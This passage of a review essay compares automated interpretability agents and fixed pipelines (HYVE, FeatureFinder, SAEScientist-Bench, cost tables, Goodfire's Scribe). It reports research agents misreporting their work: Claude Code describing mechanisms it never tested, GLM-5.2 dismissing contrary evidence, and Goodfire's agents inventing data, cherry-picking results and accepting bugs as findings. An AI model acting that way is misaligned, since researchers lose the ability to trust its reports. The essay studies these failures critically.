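An agent's results depend on whether its code runs as well as on how good its plan is. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52% of its code calls succeeded, compared with 93% of Claude's, and Claude's final descriptions were better despite its weaker plans. The errors were mostly programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions that were off by one because of the special token at the start of each sequence. If each call had an independent 52% chance of success, five in a row would fail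 only about 3% of the time, so GPT-5.4 probably repeated the same mistakes.

GPT-5.4 also left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did. Khan and colleagues attribute this to failed code. Stricter tests may also have contributed, since they refute more hypotheses. Nearly any hypothesis would pass an undemanding plan like the one for the spam circuit, so a high rate of supported hypotheses is not always a good sign.

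Better helper functions could prevent many of the coding errors without changing HYVE's stages. Interpretation errors may persist longer. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer agents still frequently misread their own measurements when searching for SAE features with no limit on their steps.

### Taking a stage away

Khan and colleagues tested what the stages contribute by running HYVE without the observation stage, so the backbone had to propose a hypothesis before seeing any measurements. They also ran it without validation, so the first hypothesis became the explanation.

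| Backbone | Component descriptions: full | No observation | No validation | Task descriptions: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

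Both stages helped Claude and Gemini. The effects on GPT-5.4 and Qwen were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, since GPT-5.4's task score varied by about four points between repeated runs. Validation did little for GPT-5.4, probably because half of its code calls failed.

Removing observation caused Claude's largest loss, 18 points on task descriptions. That is surprising if the sample inputs and outputs reveal the task. Claude may have relied too much on its own account of the components, so that a hypothesis written without evidence introduced errors into the final summary.

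Validation improved Claude's and Gemini's component descriptions by six or seven points. HYVE without validation resembles a one-shot system, except that the backbone chooses what to observe, and it scored almost 90% as high as the full version. A gain that small would be easy to miss with the coarser scores that Haklay and colleagues used. Khan and colleagues still don't consider the version without validation a real alternative, because they think a correct guess about a mechanism needs a causal test before anyone accepts it.

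### HYVE against Claude Code

In the main comparison, HYVE and Claude Code both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude Code received the same context as HYVE but no prescribed workflow. The test covered 31 tasks with 55 components.

HYVE scored higher than Claude Code on tags and component descriptions, and the two systems tied at 0.77 on task descriptions. More of HYVE's code ran (94%, compared with 69% of Claude Code's). Khan and colleagues then inspected what Claude Code had done on each task.

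| Claude Code's evidence | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At least one causal intervention | 15 |
| Observations only | 12 |
| The sample inputs and outputs, without loading the model | 4 |

In more than half of the tasks, Claude Code explained a mechanism without testing it. In four tasks, it explained the internals of a model it had never opened. Someone reading only the answers might not notice, because a description of an "x" detector can have the same wording whether or not it was tested.

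The tie on task descriptions is weak evidence, because a system can describe the task from the samples alone. In HYVE, the backbone is instructed to favor the samples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. The component scores are better evidence, and the staged system scored higher on them.

Claude Code had the tools to run an intervention in all 31 tasks, and its 15 successes show that the backbone was capable of it. A likely reason it stopped early is that it already had a plausible answer. If a model counts "x" tokens and its first MLP responds differently to "x", the obvious guess is that the MLP detects "x", and in these circuits the obvious guess is often right. MAIA also tended to settle on an answer too soon, and SAIA's designers addressed this much as Khan and colleagues did, by adding a check that the agent can't skip.

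The result is good evidence for making a causal test compulsory, but much weaker evidence for fixing the order of the stages, because HYVE differs from Claude Code in both respects. The missing comparison is with a free agent told to run at least one intervention on every component before answering. Haklay and colleagues built an agent with a similar rule, in which patching was compulsory and the rest was largely up to the model. If a free agent with this instruction did as well as HYVE, it might be preferable, because it could observe the component again after a hypothesis was refuted, which HYVE can't do.

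The programming environment may explain part of the difference. HYVE's environment provides a loaded subject model and helper functions for patching, while Claude Code apparently had to load the model itself. This setup could raise the share of code that runs successfully, whatever the order of the stages. Comparing Claude Code's descriptions in the 15 tasks where it intervened with those in the other 16 would also help. If the descriptions were no better in the tasks with interventions, something other than intervention must explain HYVE's higher component scores.

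It is also unclear how far the result would carry over to other models and circuits. Khan and colleagues ran the comparison with one backbone, and the ablations suggest that GPT-5.4 would have gained less from required validation. The circuits also give a free agent few choices, since with two components and about a dozen possible tokens, the first sensible experiment is usually enough. Freedom should help more in a larger circuit, where a result for one head can change which head to examine next.

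A staged system also did better than Claude Code in a second comparison. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with separate agents for proposing hypotheses, running experiments, verifying the results and deciding what to revise. When reproducing 16 published papers, it carried out experiments more reliably than Claude Code. But it also had a library of 32 standard methods for analysing and intervening on models, so the stages may not be why it did better.

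### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

All 84 benchmark models are artificial, so Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model from Meta. The circuit adds three numbers in prompts of the form "A+B+C=". Other researchers had described the circuit in general terms in a paper that appeared after the backbones' reported training cutoffs. Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand, using 99 prompts that the model always answered correctly.

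Three attention heads each carry one of the numbers to the final position. Removing head 16.21, which carries A, lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 19%. Two more heads act as backups for the one that carries C, and an MLP in layer 20 does some intermediate computation.

The other four components are decoys that look important under the logit lens but that the model hardly needs. The MLP in layer 31 is the clearest case. Its logit-lens output has the right answer among the top five tokens for 57% of prompts, yet removing it lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

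Three people rated HYVE's description of each component, and the majority verdict counted.

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on head 16.1, one of the backups, shows that a staged loop can replace a failed hypothesis with a better one. The head attends mainly to C, so Claude first proposed that it is the main carrier of C and predicted that removing it would hurt accuracy. Accuracy didn't change, so Claude rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when the other two C heads are missing. Removing all three caused a further large drop in accuracy, as predicted.

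This is the OR-gate problem that ACDC fails on, and ACDC would have discarded the head after the first test. HYVE also ran its stages in a fixed order, but Claude wrote each test and could design the second around the failure of the first, so in this case it didn't need the freedom to change the order.

Gemini's result is more worrying. It wrote the best descriptions on the benchmark, but here it got only one component out of ten right. Khan and colleagues found that it often treated logit-lens results or token positions as proof of a causal role. The four decoys test for this mistake, but Gemini gave seven wrong answers, so it must have misdescribed at least three of the components that do matter. HYVE requires every backbone to run an intervention, yet Gemini evidently still gave more weight to correlational evidence.

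Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the backbones. Khan and colleagues also ran only HYVE on this circuit, although the circuit's backups and decoys would have made Claude Code's freedom more useful than it was on the small circuits. They recommend using such systems to assist human researchers, and keeping failed and unfinished experiments visible so that a person can review them.

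## Can an agent find the right component when nobody points to it?

The systems that write labels start from a component someone has already chosen. But a researcher often has only a concept in mind, such as text in Portuguese, and wants to know which part of the model represents it. One SAE dictionary for a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B has 131,072 features, too many to investigate one by one. A program can measure all of them on the same texts and rank them by a formula. Alternatively, an agent can write its own texts, compare a few candidates and decide when it has found the right one.

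### Ranking every feature by a fixed procedure

FeatureFinder, the companion of the FeatureExplainer in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, ranks features by formula. The user supplies prompts sorted into groups, for example by language, and software goes through the same steps each time:

1. *Measure.* Run the prompts through the subject model and fill a matrix A, in which A_ij is the activation of feature j on prompt i, summarised over the prompt's tokens.
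2. *Normalise.* Rescale each prompt's activations and take logarithms, so that a few very large values don't dominate.
3. *Connect.* Compress each prompt's row to at most 200 numbers and link the prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours.
4. *Cluster.* Split this graph into clusters of closely linked prompts.
5. *Test.* For each group and each feature, use a Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether activations tend to rank higher inside the group than outside it.
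6. *Correct.* Adjust the p-values with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. Without it, a test of thousands of features would let some through by luck.
7. *Filter.* Keep features with an adjusted p-value below 0.001 and a large enough difference between the groups, including a Cohen's d above 0.3. Rank them by a combined score.
8. *Screen.* Ask a language model whether each candidate is specific and relevant.

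It is unclear how much the clustering contributes. The paper's main text describes running the test on the user's labeled groups, which would make clusters unnecessary, while the appendix describes running it on the clusters. On 10,000 prompts in 20 languages, the clusters matched the true languages better than clusters from two standard methods did. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, was 0.32, against 0.13 and 0.12. But on 3,400 prompts in 17 languages, the default settings produced 271 clusters and an index of 0.02. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. If they are right, a user with only a few thousand prompts can't rely on the clusters.

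The final screening removes nearly everything that passes the statistical filters. The table gives the results for five language families in the first layer of Gemma-2-2b.

| Language family | Candidates found | Kept after screening | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semitic | 3,394 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Romance | 2,453 | 18 | 0.7% |
| East Asian | 1,182 | 7 | 0.6% |
| Germanic | 753 | 30 | 4.0% |
| Slavic | 571 | 8 | 1.4% |

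Of 8,353 candidates, the language model kept 69. The statistics narrow the field, but the model's judgment does most of the choosing.

The surviving features activated more strongly on prompts from their own category than on random controls, as did the features for Python code, mathematics and harmful content. This is weak evidence, because the procedure selected the features for that difference and the paper doesn't describe testing them on new prompts.

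A more convincing test compared FeatureFinder with earlier human work. Other researchers had studied a small model of Python code, trained so that most of its weights are zero, and had found by hand four first-layer neurons that help it close quotation marks. FeatureFinder recovered two of the four in under two minutes, compared with about a day for a person. One of the neurons it missed works on a signal that FeatureFinder didn't measure. The other responds to both single and double quotes, so it doesn't distinguish the two groups of prompts that the user had supplied. Adding a group for all quoted strings might have revealed it, but a fixed procedure has no step for adding a group.

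### Features that follow the words

Such a ranking can also select features that respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features found by comparing step-by-step reasoning with ordinary text. They took each feature's highest activation on each text and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. But words such as "wait", "but" and "let" are also more common in reasoning text, so a feature that detects one of them would rank highly too.

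To check, software inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features activated. The test tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the strongest effect, which made a positive result more likely, but the proportions are still high. No feature passed every test, because for the remaining features a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but activated them, and texts that paraphrased reasoning but did not activate them.

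Ma and colleagues require a feature to keep its activation when someone rewords the reasoning. This is a strict standard, and a model could represent reasoning across many features without any single one meeting it. The more useful lesson for finding features is that inserting tokens is a fixed procedure, which a programmer could add to the end of any ranking. Token insertion caught a large share of the misleading candidates, and only the rest required purpose-written counterexamples.

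### Twenty concepts and ten agents

SAEScientist-Bench, which Tan and colleagues built in 2026, has an agent do the search. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent receives a concept, such as Turkish, cats, tax filing or clinical symptoms, and a layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. It must submit the one feature, out of 131,072, that best represents the concept.

The agent's main tool accepts up to 64 texts at a time and returns either the most active features or the activations of candidate features that the agent names. The agent writes the texts, picks the candidates and decides when to stop, with a limit of one hour. It has no internet access, so it can't look up labels on Neuronpedia.

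Each task also has a reference feature, called Expert. Software compares the agent's choice with Expert on three scores, using texts the agent never sees: eight that express the concept, eight near misses (such as an English sentence about Portuguese grammar) and four unrelated ones. A feature's activation on a text is the average of its three highest token activations.

Rank = 100 × 2r_exp / (r_f + r_exp)

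Here r_f is the average position of the agent's feature when all features are sorted by activation on the eight positive texts, and r_exp is Expert's position. A feature as prominent as Expert scores 100, and a more prominent one can score up to 200.

Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2·AUROC − 1)

The AUROC is the chance that a positive text activates the feature more than a control does. Perfect separation scores 100 and guessing scores 0.

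Steering = 100 × max(0, (T_f − max(T_base, T_random)) / 4)

GPT-4o rates how strongly the concept appears in the model's replies on a scale from 0 to 4. T_f is the rating with feature steering, T_base is the rating without steering, and T_random is the rating with steering along a random direction of equal length. The overall score is the average of the three.

| Score | Expert | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
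| Overall | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |

The agents came close to Expert at finding features that separate texts with the concept from other texts, but did much worse at finding features that make the model produce the concept.

### An invented test and a misread result

Claude Opus 5 did well on the cat task. One candidate had an activation of 32.9 on a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill, slightly above Expert's 31.0. Opus 5 then tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", which contain "cat" but aren't about cats. The candidate's activations were 44.0 and 24.5, while Expert's were 1.3 and 0, so Opus 5 rejected the candidate and submitted Expert.

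Software could easily have compared those numbers, but something first had to come up with "Copycat killer" as a test. Standard controls for a cat feature would more likely be sentences about dogs or unrelated topics, and a feature that detected only the letters "cat" would pass them.

Tan and colleagues conclude that the rejected candidate detected the letters "cat", but another of their logs casts doubt on this. While searching for a Portuguese feature in the same layer, Kimi K3 rejected a feature with the same number because its activation was 35.3 on an English text about buying fruit at a market, which doesn't contain those letters. If both searches used the same dictionary, as the task list implies, the feature is much less specific than a letter detector. Opus 5 still made the right choice, but the explanation may be wrong, and testing an ordinary unrelated sentence might also have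 ruled the candidate out.

On the Portuguese task, Opus 5 designed a sensible test but misread the result. It wrote the same passage, about a trip to a bakery, in three languages. The feature it submitted had an activation of 3.8 on the Portuguese version, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English. The submission scored 13.9 overall, and steering with the feature produced no Portuguese. Opus 5 would have avoided this mistake with a rule to reject any feature that activates as strongly on a matched control as on the target text.

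GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake on clinical symptoms. It wrote a patient history that contained no symptoms, and the feature it had chosen activated at 70.3 on that text. GLM-5.2 dismissed this activation as negligible in its report. When software steered the model with the feature and asked it to introduce itself, the reply began "I am a 32-year-old male presenting with a history of hypertension".

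### When the reference feature fails

The rule that would have stopped Opus 5 would also reject Expert on some texts. GPT-5.6 Sol compared three Portuguese candidates on texts of its own:

| Text | Expert | Feature chosen by GPT-5.6 Luna | Feature chosen by Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, about Sunday mornings | 21.0 | 33.8 | 7.0 |
| Portuguese, booking a restaurant table | 26.8 | 0 | 6.6 |
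| Spanish translation of the Sunday text | 0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| English, about the Portuguese language | 33.7 | 3.4 | 0 |

Expert responded more to English text about Portuguese than to text in Portuguese. Claude Opus 4.8 found the same weakness with a French text about Brazil, which activated Expert at 45.6, compared with 10.0 for a Portuguese text. Translations alone would not have revealed this. Both agents had to separate the language from the subject, so these examples show more clearly than "Copycat killer" what an agent gains by inventing its own tests.

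Sol earned little credit for this on the benchmark. The feature it submitted separated the evaluation texts perfectly and steered slightly better than Expert (88.8 against 85.0). But its activations were weaker, so its average position in the dictionary was 643, compared with 13 for Expert. Sol therefore received a rank score of 100 × 26/656, or about 4, and an overall score of 64. Kimi K3's controls didn't reveal the problem, so it submitted Expert and scored 95.

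Expert also has an advantage on selectivity. For most concepts, the benchmark's designers checked the reference feature on the same texts they later used for scoring, which almost guaranteed a near-perfect score. The agents' six-point shortfall here is therefore hard to interpret.

On one task, property listings, the agents' choices clearly steered better than the reference. Expert's steering effect was 0.39 out of 1, while two features that agents submitted reached 0.90 and 0.94. However, steering with them made 33% and 53% of the replies, respectively, incoherent or badly repetitive, which the steering score doesn't penalise. Sol and Grok 4.6 preferred the first feature because it responded less to other advertisements, and Kimi K3 preferred the second because it covered more listings. Someone would have to decide what the feature was for before further measurements could settle the choice.

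### More searching, similar scores

The amount of searching varied widely and had little to do with the result. The table gives averages per investigation for six of the ten agents.

| Agent | Texts written | Features tested directly | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 39 | 32 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78 | 80 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51 | 14 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83 | 67 | 59.6 |
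| GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | 20 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 22 | 50.3 |

Overall score has a rank correlation of −0.21 with the number of texts and 0.16 with the number of features tested. With only ten agents, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of searching from the model's ability, so a given agent might still do better with more tests. Checking this would require running one model under several different limits on testing.

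According to the logs, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 seldom failed to find the reference feature, Expert, but they often submitted something else. Opus 5 came across Expert in at least 57 of its 60 investigations and submitted it in 25. Sonnet 5 came across it in at least 54 of 60 and submitted it in 24. When Opus 5 chose something else, it had usually tested Expert first (27 times), while Sonnet 5 had more often passed over Expert without testing it (21 times). Some of these rejections may have been reasonable, as Sol's was.

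The choices also often changed between runs. Kimi K3 submitted the same feature in all three runs on half of the tasks, and Grok 4.6 did so on only 35%.

### A steering test the agents didn't have

Tan and colleagues interpret the low steering scores as a weakness in causal validation. But the agents' tool returned only activations and ranks, so the agents could not steer the model before submitting a feature.

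In one run of the Portuguese task, seven of the ten agents submitted features with a steering score of zero, while the other three scored between 84 and 89. Steering briefly with each final candidate would have separated the two groups. Taking the best of Grok 4.6's three submissions for each task raises its steering score from 31.5 to 46.0, which suggests how much such a check could add. This gain is an upper limit, because the same prompts were used to pick the best submission and to score it.

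The missing tool is probably not the whole explanation, because the designers chose most of the Expert features by their activations too, and those features steer much better on average.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, use an automatic check that takes little compute to distinguish features that detect something in the input from features that push the model towards particular words. They find that few features do both. One feature in Gemma-2 activates on "primary", but turning it up moderately has no visible effect, and turning it up further makes the model repeat "school". Turning up another feature, for "hair", makes the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

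Their *output score* starts with the twenty tokens that the feature promotes most according to the logit lens. Software strengthens the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and finds which of those tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

and the output score is P with the feature strengthened minus P without it. The check takes a single run of the model per feature.

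On AxBench, a steering benchmark scored from 0 to 2, features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT averaged 0.29. The average rose to 0.55 when Arad and colleagues filtered out features with an output score below 0.1. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, scored 0.60, and asking for the concept in the prompt scored 1.08. The filter improves the average partly by dropping concepts whose features steer badly. SAEScientist-Bench requires an answer for every concept, so the gain there could be smaller.

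Researchers have not yet settled on the best formula for this check. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that selecting features by how they change the model's confidence in its next token works better than selecting them by output score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best approach for steering, and that similar, lower-ranked features can work about as well.

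### The baseline nobody ran

SAEScientist-Bench compares the agents with one another and with Expert, but not with any system that works without an agent. MAIA's designers compared the robust neurons it chose for a dog classifier with random and statistical selections. Two similar baselines would be easy to run here. In the first, a language model would write all the positive and control texts at once, and software would calculate the selectivity of all 131,072 features and pick the highest-scoring one. The second would search Neuronpedia's existing labels for the name of the concept.

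The selectivity ranking might do well because it covers the entire dictionary. An agent sees only the features that are most active on its texts, and a selective feature can be too weak to appear among them. Sol's eventual choice for Portuguese was missing from its first eight lists of 80 features, and Sol found it only after extending the lists to 500. Most of the Expert features also came from a fairly mechanical procedure, in which the designers retrieved candidates with six positive and six negative texts, then checked them on twenty more.

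The agents' freedom to choose experiments would have added nothing to the average if such a script scored 65, and a lot if it scored 40. The benchmark measures which agents search better, but it doesn't test whether a script could search as well as they do.

The closest evidence comes from *Steering LLMs?*, in which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) choose features for Gemma-2-9B without an agent. They use posts that users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange have already tagged by topic. For every feature and tag, software measures how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the feature predicts the tag. It then discards rare tags, removes features with a low output score and keeps the 50 best pairs. On AxBench, these features steered almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as a prompt.

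This fixed pipeline chooses which concepts and features to keep, so it never has to find a feature for a difficult concept. It also needs thousands of posts tagged by people. An agent can start from a one-line description and write its own examples, which matters most for concepts that no one has labeled.

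## What does each design give up?

An agent in SAEScientist-Bench has an hour to find one feature among 131,072. A fixed pipeline could label every feature in that dictionary for less than $100, but it would use the same kind of evidence and the same tests for each one, whether or not they suited that feature.

### The price of a full dictionary

Paulo and colleagues estimate that labeling a million features with Llama 3.1 70b costs $200, which comes to $26 for this dictionary. That estimate looks low, because their scoring costs imply a price of about 34 cents per million tokens, and at that price the forty excerpts in each prompt would alone cost about $440 per million features. Even so, writing the labels is a small part of the total cost, since testing each one on 100 texts with both detection and fuzzing would add about $1,700.

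A pipeline can also put more computation into each component without choosing its own experiments. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) labeled all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Each neuron got two labels because neurons in this model can have strong negative activations as well as positive ones. For each label, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates, a small simulator scored them, and software kept the best. On 100 neurons, the chosen labels had an average simulation score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert who could see the scores and revise.

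This result partly fills a gap in the evidence for staged loops, because the experiments with the FeatureExplainer and NeuronScope didn't compare revision with writing more one-shot labels. Choi and colleagues found that the best label's score rises quickly over the first few candidates, then levels off. Part of the rise is luck. When they rescored the chosen labels for 100 neurons on new text, the scores differed by 0.04 on average and were often slightly lower.

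The most detailed cost figures for agents come from HYVE. Khan and colleagues' totals work out to between $0.21 and $0.91 per component, depending on the backbone. The table scales these prices to 131,072 components. It includes the cost of the language models that write and score the explanations, but not the cost of running the subject model.

| Work | Published price | For 131,072 components |
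|---|---|---|
| One-shot labels, Llama 3.1 70b | $200 per million | $26 |
| Detection and fuzzing, Llama 3.1 70b | $1,264 per 100,000 | $1,700 |
| Simulation in a single pass, Llama 3.1 70b | $3,600 per 100,000 | $4,700 |
| Best of 25 labels, with simulation | $0.046 each | $6,000 |
| HYVE, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.21 each | $27,000 |
| HYVE, GPT-5.4 | $0.48 each | $62,000 |
| HYVE, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.91 each | $119,000 |
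| Simulation token by token, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $219,100 per 100,000 | $287,000 |

The comparison is rough, since the prices date from different years and HYVE explains heads and MLP layers in tiny models. But the last row shows that a fixed pipeline isn't always cheaper. Many commercial models allow only token-by-token simulation, because their providers don't release the probabilities that the faster version needs. Pipelines became cheap when researchers adopted simpler tests and open models. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. That price includes scoring each label on only five texts.

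HYVE is expensive mainly because it processes so many input tokens. With Claude as the backbone model, it used 34.5 million on 163 components, or about 212,000 per component. Choi and colleagues' pipeline used about 2,200 per candidate label. Much of the difference is probably because an agent usually has to reread its earlier plans, code and results at every step.

The open-ended agent that Haklay and colleagues built for circuits averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. At that rate, 131,072 features would need about 1.9 million tool calls in 590,000 rounds. Many agents could work at once, but each must finish one round before planning the next.

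### Features with no examples

A pipeline that processes the whole dictionary may still leave many features unlabeled. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9b in blocks of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the features in each 131,000-feature dictionary (nearly 20,000 per layer) never activated, and 30% activated no more than 200 times.

Much of this gap came from the choice of text. Only 5% of features never activated with blocks of 1,024 tokens, and only 1% with a dataset closer to the model's training data, even in short blocks. The explainer is also limited by short text, since it reads excerpts of only 32 tokens. Paulo and colleagues expect it to do badly on features that depend on longer passages, and they left those features for later work.

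An agent can write a longer passage or a text on a rare subject, but it needs some idea of what to write. In the FIND experiments, GPT-4 often failed to find any word that activated the function. One possible clue is the list of tokens that a feature promotes, which software can calculate from the model's weights without any activating text.

### Paying for the search in advance

Training a specialised explainer shifts some of the computation from individual investigations to training. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidate labels for each of 2,000 neurons and kept the highest-scoring label for each. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write that label directly from the neuron's examples. The original model needed about 150 candidates to match the score that the fine-tuned model reached with 50. They then used the best labels for 8,000 neurons to train a much smaller model,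 Llama 3.1 8B, which scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini.

Choi and colleagues also trained the simulator, because prompting a large model to score 25 candidates for every neuron would have cost too much. But a simulator trained on machine-written labels may learn links between wording and activations that no human reader would notice, and then give high scores to labels that tell people little. When they rescored the labels with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, the machine labels still scored higher than the human ones, 0.38 to 0.34, so the trained simulator doesn't account for their whole lead.

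These explainers still read examples of text. Paulo and colleagues describe a more direct method, in which the subject model explains its own features. Software prompts the model for the meaning of a placeholder word and patches the feature's activation into the residual stream at that word. The model's continuation is the label. Because this method needs only one pass and no search for examples, it could take very little compute.

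A one-pass explainer leaves no record of tests that a reader could check. It can also repeat the mistakes in its training labels. Choi and colleagues trained their explainers on labels chosen mostly for how well they predict the strongest activations, so the explainers, like the labels, probably miss patterns in weaker ones.

### Scores that can be compared

Paulo and colleagues choose the test texts for every feature by the same rule, so a researcher can rank the labels or compare two dictionaries. These comparisons are harder when an agent writes its own tests, because it tests each label differently.

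An agent can score a worse label higher if it gives that label easier tests. Suppose it tests label A on eight near misses and label B on eight unrelated sentences. Label A gets six right, a score of 0.75, and label B gets all eight right, a score of 1. If software then runs both labels on all sixteen texts, label A also gets the eight unrelated sentences right and scores 14 out of 16, or 0.88. Label B gets only two of the near misses right and scores 10 out of 16, or 0.63.

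The FeatureExplainer standardises part of this process. Its instructions in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* tell the backbone to get its code from a tool and not to change that code unless instructed. The backbone saves each result in a standard file and adds a row to a shared table. The main score is still hard to compare across features because it is an average rank among the candidate labels for one feature, so a label can rank first simply because the other candidates are poor. Cohen's d has the same form for every feature, but the backbone writes new controls for each label.

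A simple remedy is to let an agent investigate freely and then score its final label with the pipeline's test, as Parkhamchuk and Payne did when they compared their agent with Delphi. This remedy is only as good as the test, which may not measure the details that made the investigation worthwhile.

### How much do repeated runs differ?

Repeated runs of an agent can differ in their experiments as well as their wording. Comparing two systems with the same backbone, such as the agent and the one-shot system of Haklay and colleagues, helps show how much this matters. The table gives the variation in silhouette score, their measure of how tightly a circuit's heads are grouped, around its average over each system's fifteen groupings.

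| Circuit | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | ±0.09 | ±0.13 |
| IOI, Pythia | ±0.10 | ±0.08 |
| Acronyms | ±0.17 | ±0.10 |
| Colored objects | ±0.07 | ±0.05 |
| Entity tracking | ±0.02 | ±0.02 |

The agent varied more than the pipeline on three circuits, less on one and equally on the last. Choosing experiments may add some variation, but much of the variation comes from using a language model to interpret the results and group the heads, which both systems do.

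HYVE's averages were fairly steady when Khan and colleagues ran it three times on 31 circuits, with the three commercial backbones set to pick the most probable next token wherever possible. The standard deviation of the task score was 0.05 for Claude, 0.04 for GPT-5.4 and 0.01 for Gemini. The share of GPT-5.4's code that ran varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.07. These figures don't show whether HYVE got the same components right each time.

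A pipeline's average score can be steady even when its scores for individual features are unstable, as van der Ben and colleagues found when they drew new examples. The designer can at least save the examples and reuse them to give two explainers the same test. With an agent, the second experiment depends on how the agent interpreted the first, so the designer can't fix the full set of experiments in advance.

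### One error in every record

A fixed pipeline can also repeat a mistake perfectly. In August 2023, OpenAI announced that it had run its GPT-2 models with the wrong version of GELU, the nonlinear function inside their MLP layers. The function is

GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard normal distribution is less than x. Programs compute this in slightly different ways, and OpenAI had used a faster implementation than GPT-2's original one. The model's behavior was very similar, but the activations that went into the labels and scores were slightly wrong throughout the dataset.

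In GPT-2 small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by more than 0.17. These errors probably didn't affect most labels. If a neuron's highest activation is 5, each step on the explainer's scale of 0 to 10 is worth 0.5, and an error of 0.009 will rarely change the rounded number. A test that counts every activation above zero would be more sensitive, because a tiny error can move a value across zero.

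The fault affected every neuron, but the design meant OpenAI could correct it in one place and rerun the pipeline. OpenAI's notice didn't announce new labels, so it's unclear whether anyone did this.

Agents can share a fault too, if it lies in a tool they all call. But they also write their own code, so each investigation can contain a different mistake. Correcting one script doesn't fix the others, and a second run may use different experiments. Finding the affected explanations requires going through the logs.

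### What Goodfire saw in its own agent

*You and Your Research Agent*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several months of work with Scribe, an agent the company built to run experiments. Scribe works in a computational notebook, which keeps a loaded model in memory and stores the code, results and commentary together. In an early trial, Goodfire gave it a genomics model, an SAE and the genome of *E. coli*, and asked it to find interesting features. One of the features it found responds to ribosomal RNA and had already appeared in the paper on that model.

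Goodfire also found that its agents were too optimistic, in several ways:

- *Inventing data.* When a bug or a blocked download stopped an experiment, an agent might generate artificial data and plot the trend it expected to see.
- *Choosing favourable results.* An agent might build its write-up around the one input in a hundred that worked. It might also call an F1 score of 0.5 "meaningful signal". F1 combines precision and recall, and if half the test cases are positive, answering "yes" every time scores 0.67.
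- *Taking bugs for discoveries.* A mistake in the code could produce an accuracy of 100%, and the agent would accept it.

Goodfire traces the problem to the lack of a clear test for success. A programming agent can keep working until its test suite passes, but a research agent has no equivalent, so it has to judge when to accept a null result and when a result is too good to be true. MAIA's confirmation bias looks like the same weakness on a smaller scale.

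Goodfire's main remedy is a second model that acts as a critic. The critic can review a finished experiment, watch a running one and interrupt it, or answer a researcher's questions about the session. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code written by Claude Sonnet 4. Goodfire also runs several agents on the same question and counts matching conclusions as a form of replication. That evidence is weaker when the agents use the same underlying model, because they may make the same mistake.

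This is a company's account of its own tool. Goodfire doesn't report how often each failure occurred or how many the critics caught. It also used models from 2025 and expects many of these behaviours to disappear as models improve.

### Checking research against its code

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such problems occur in a collection of 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent built on Scribe tried to reproduce a known result, such as the IOI circuit. In another ten, it worked on an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers had written the other ten.

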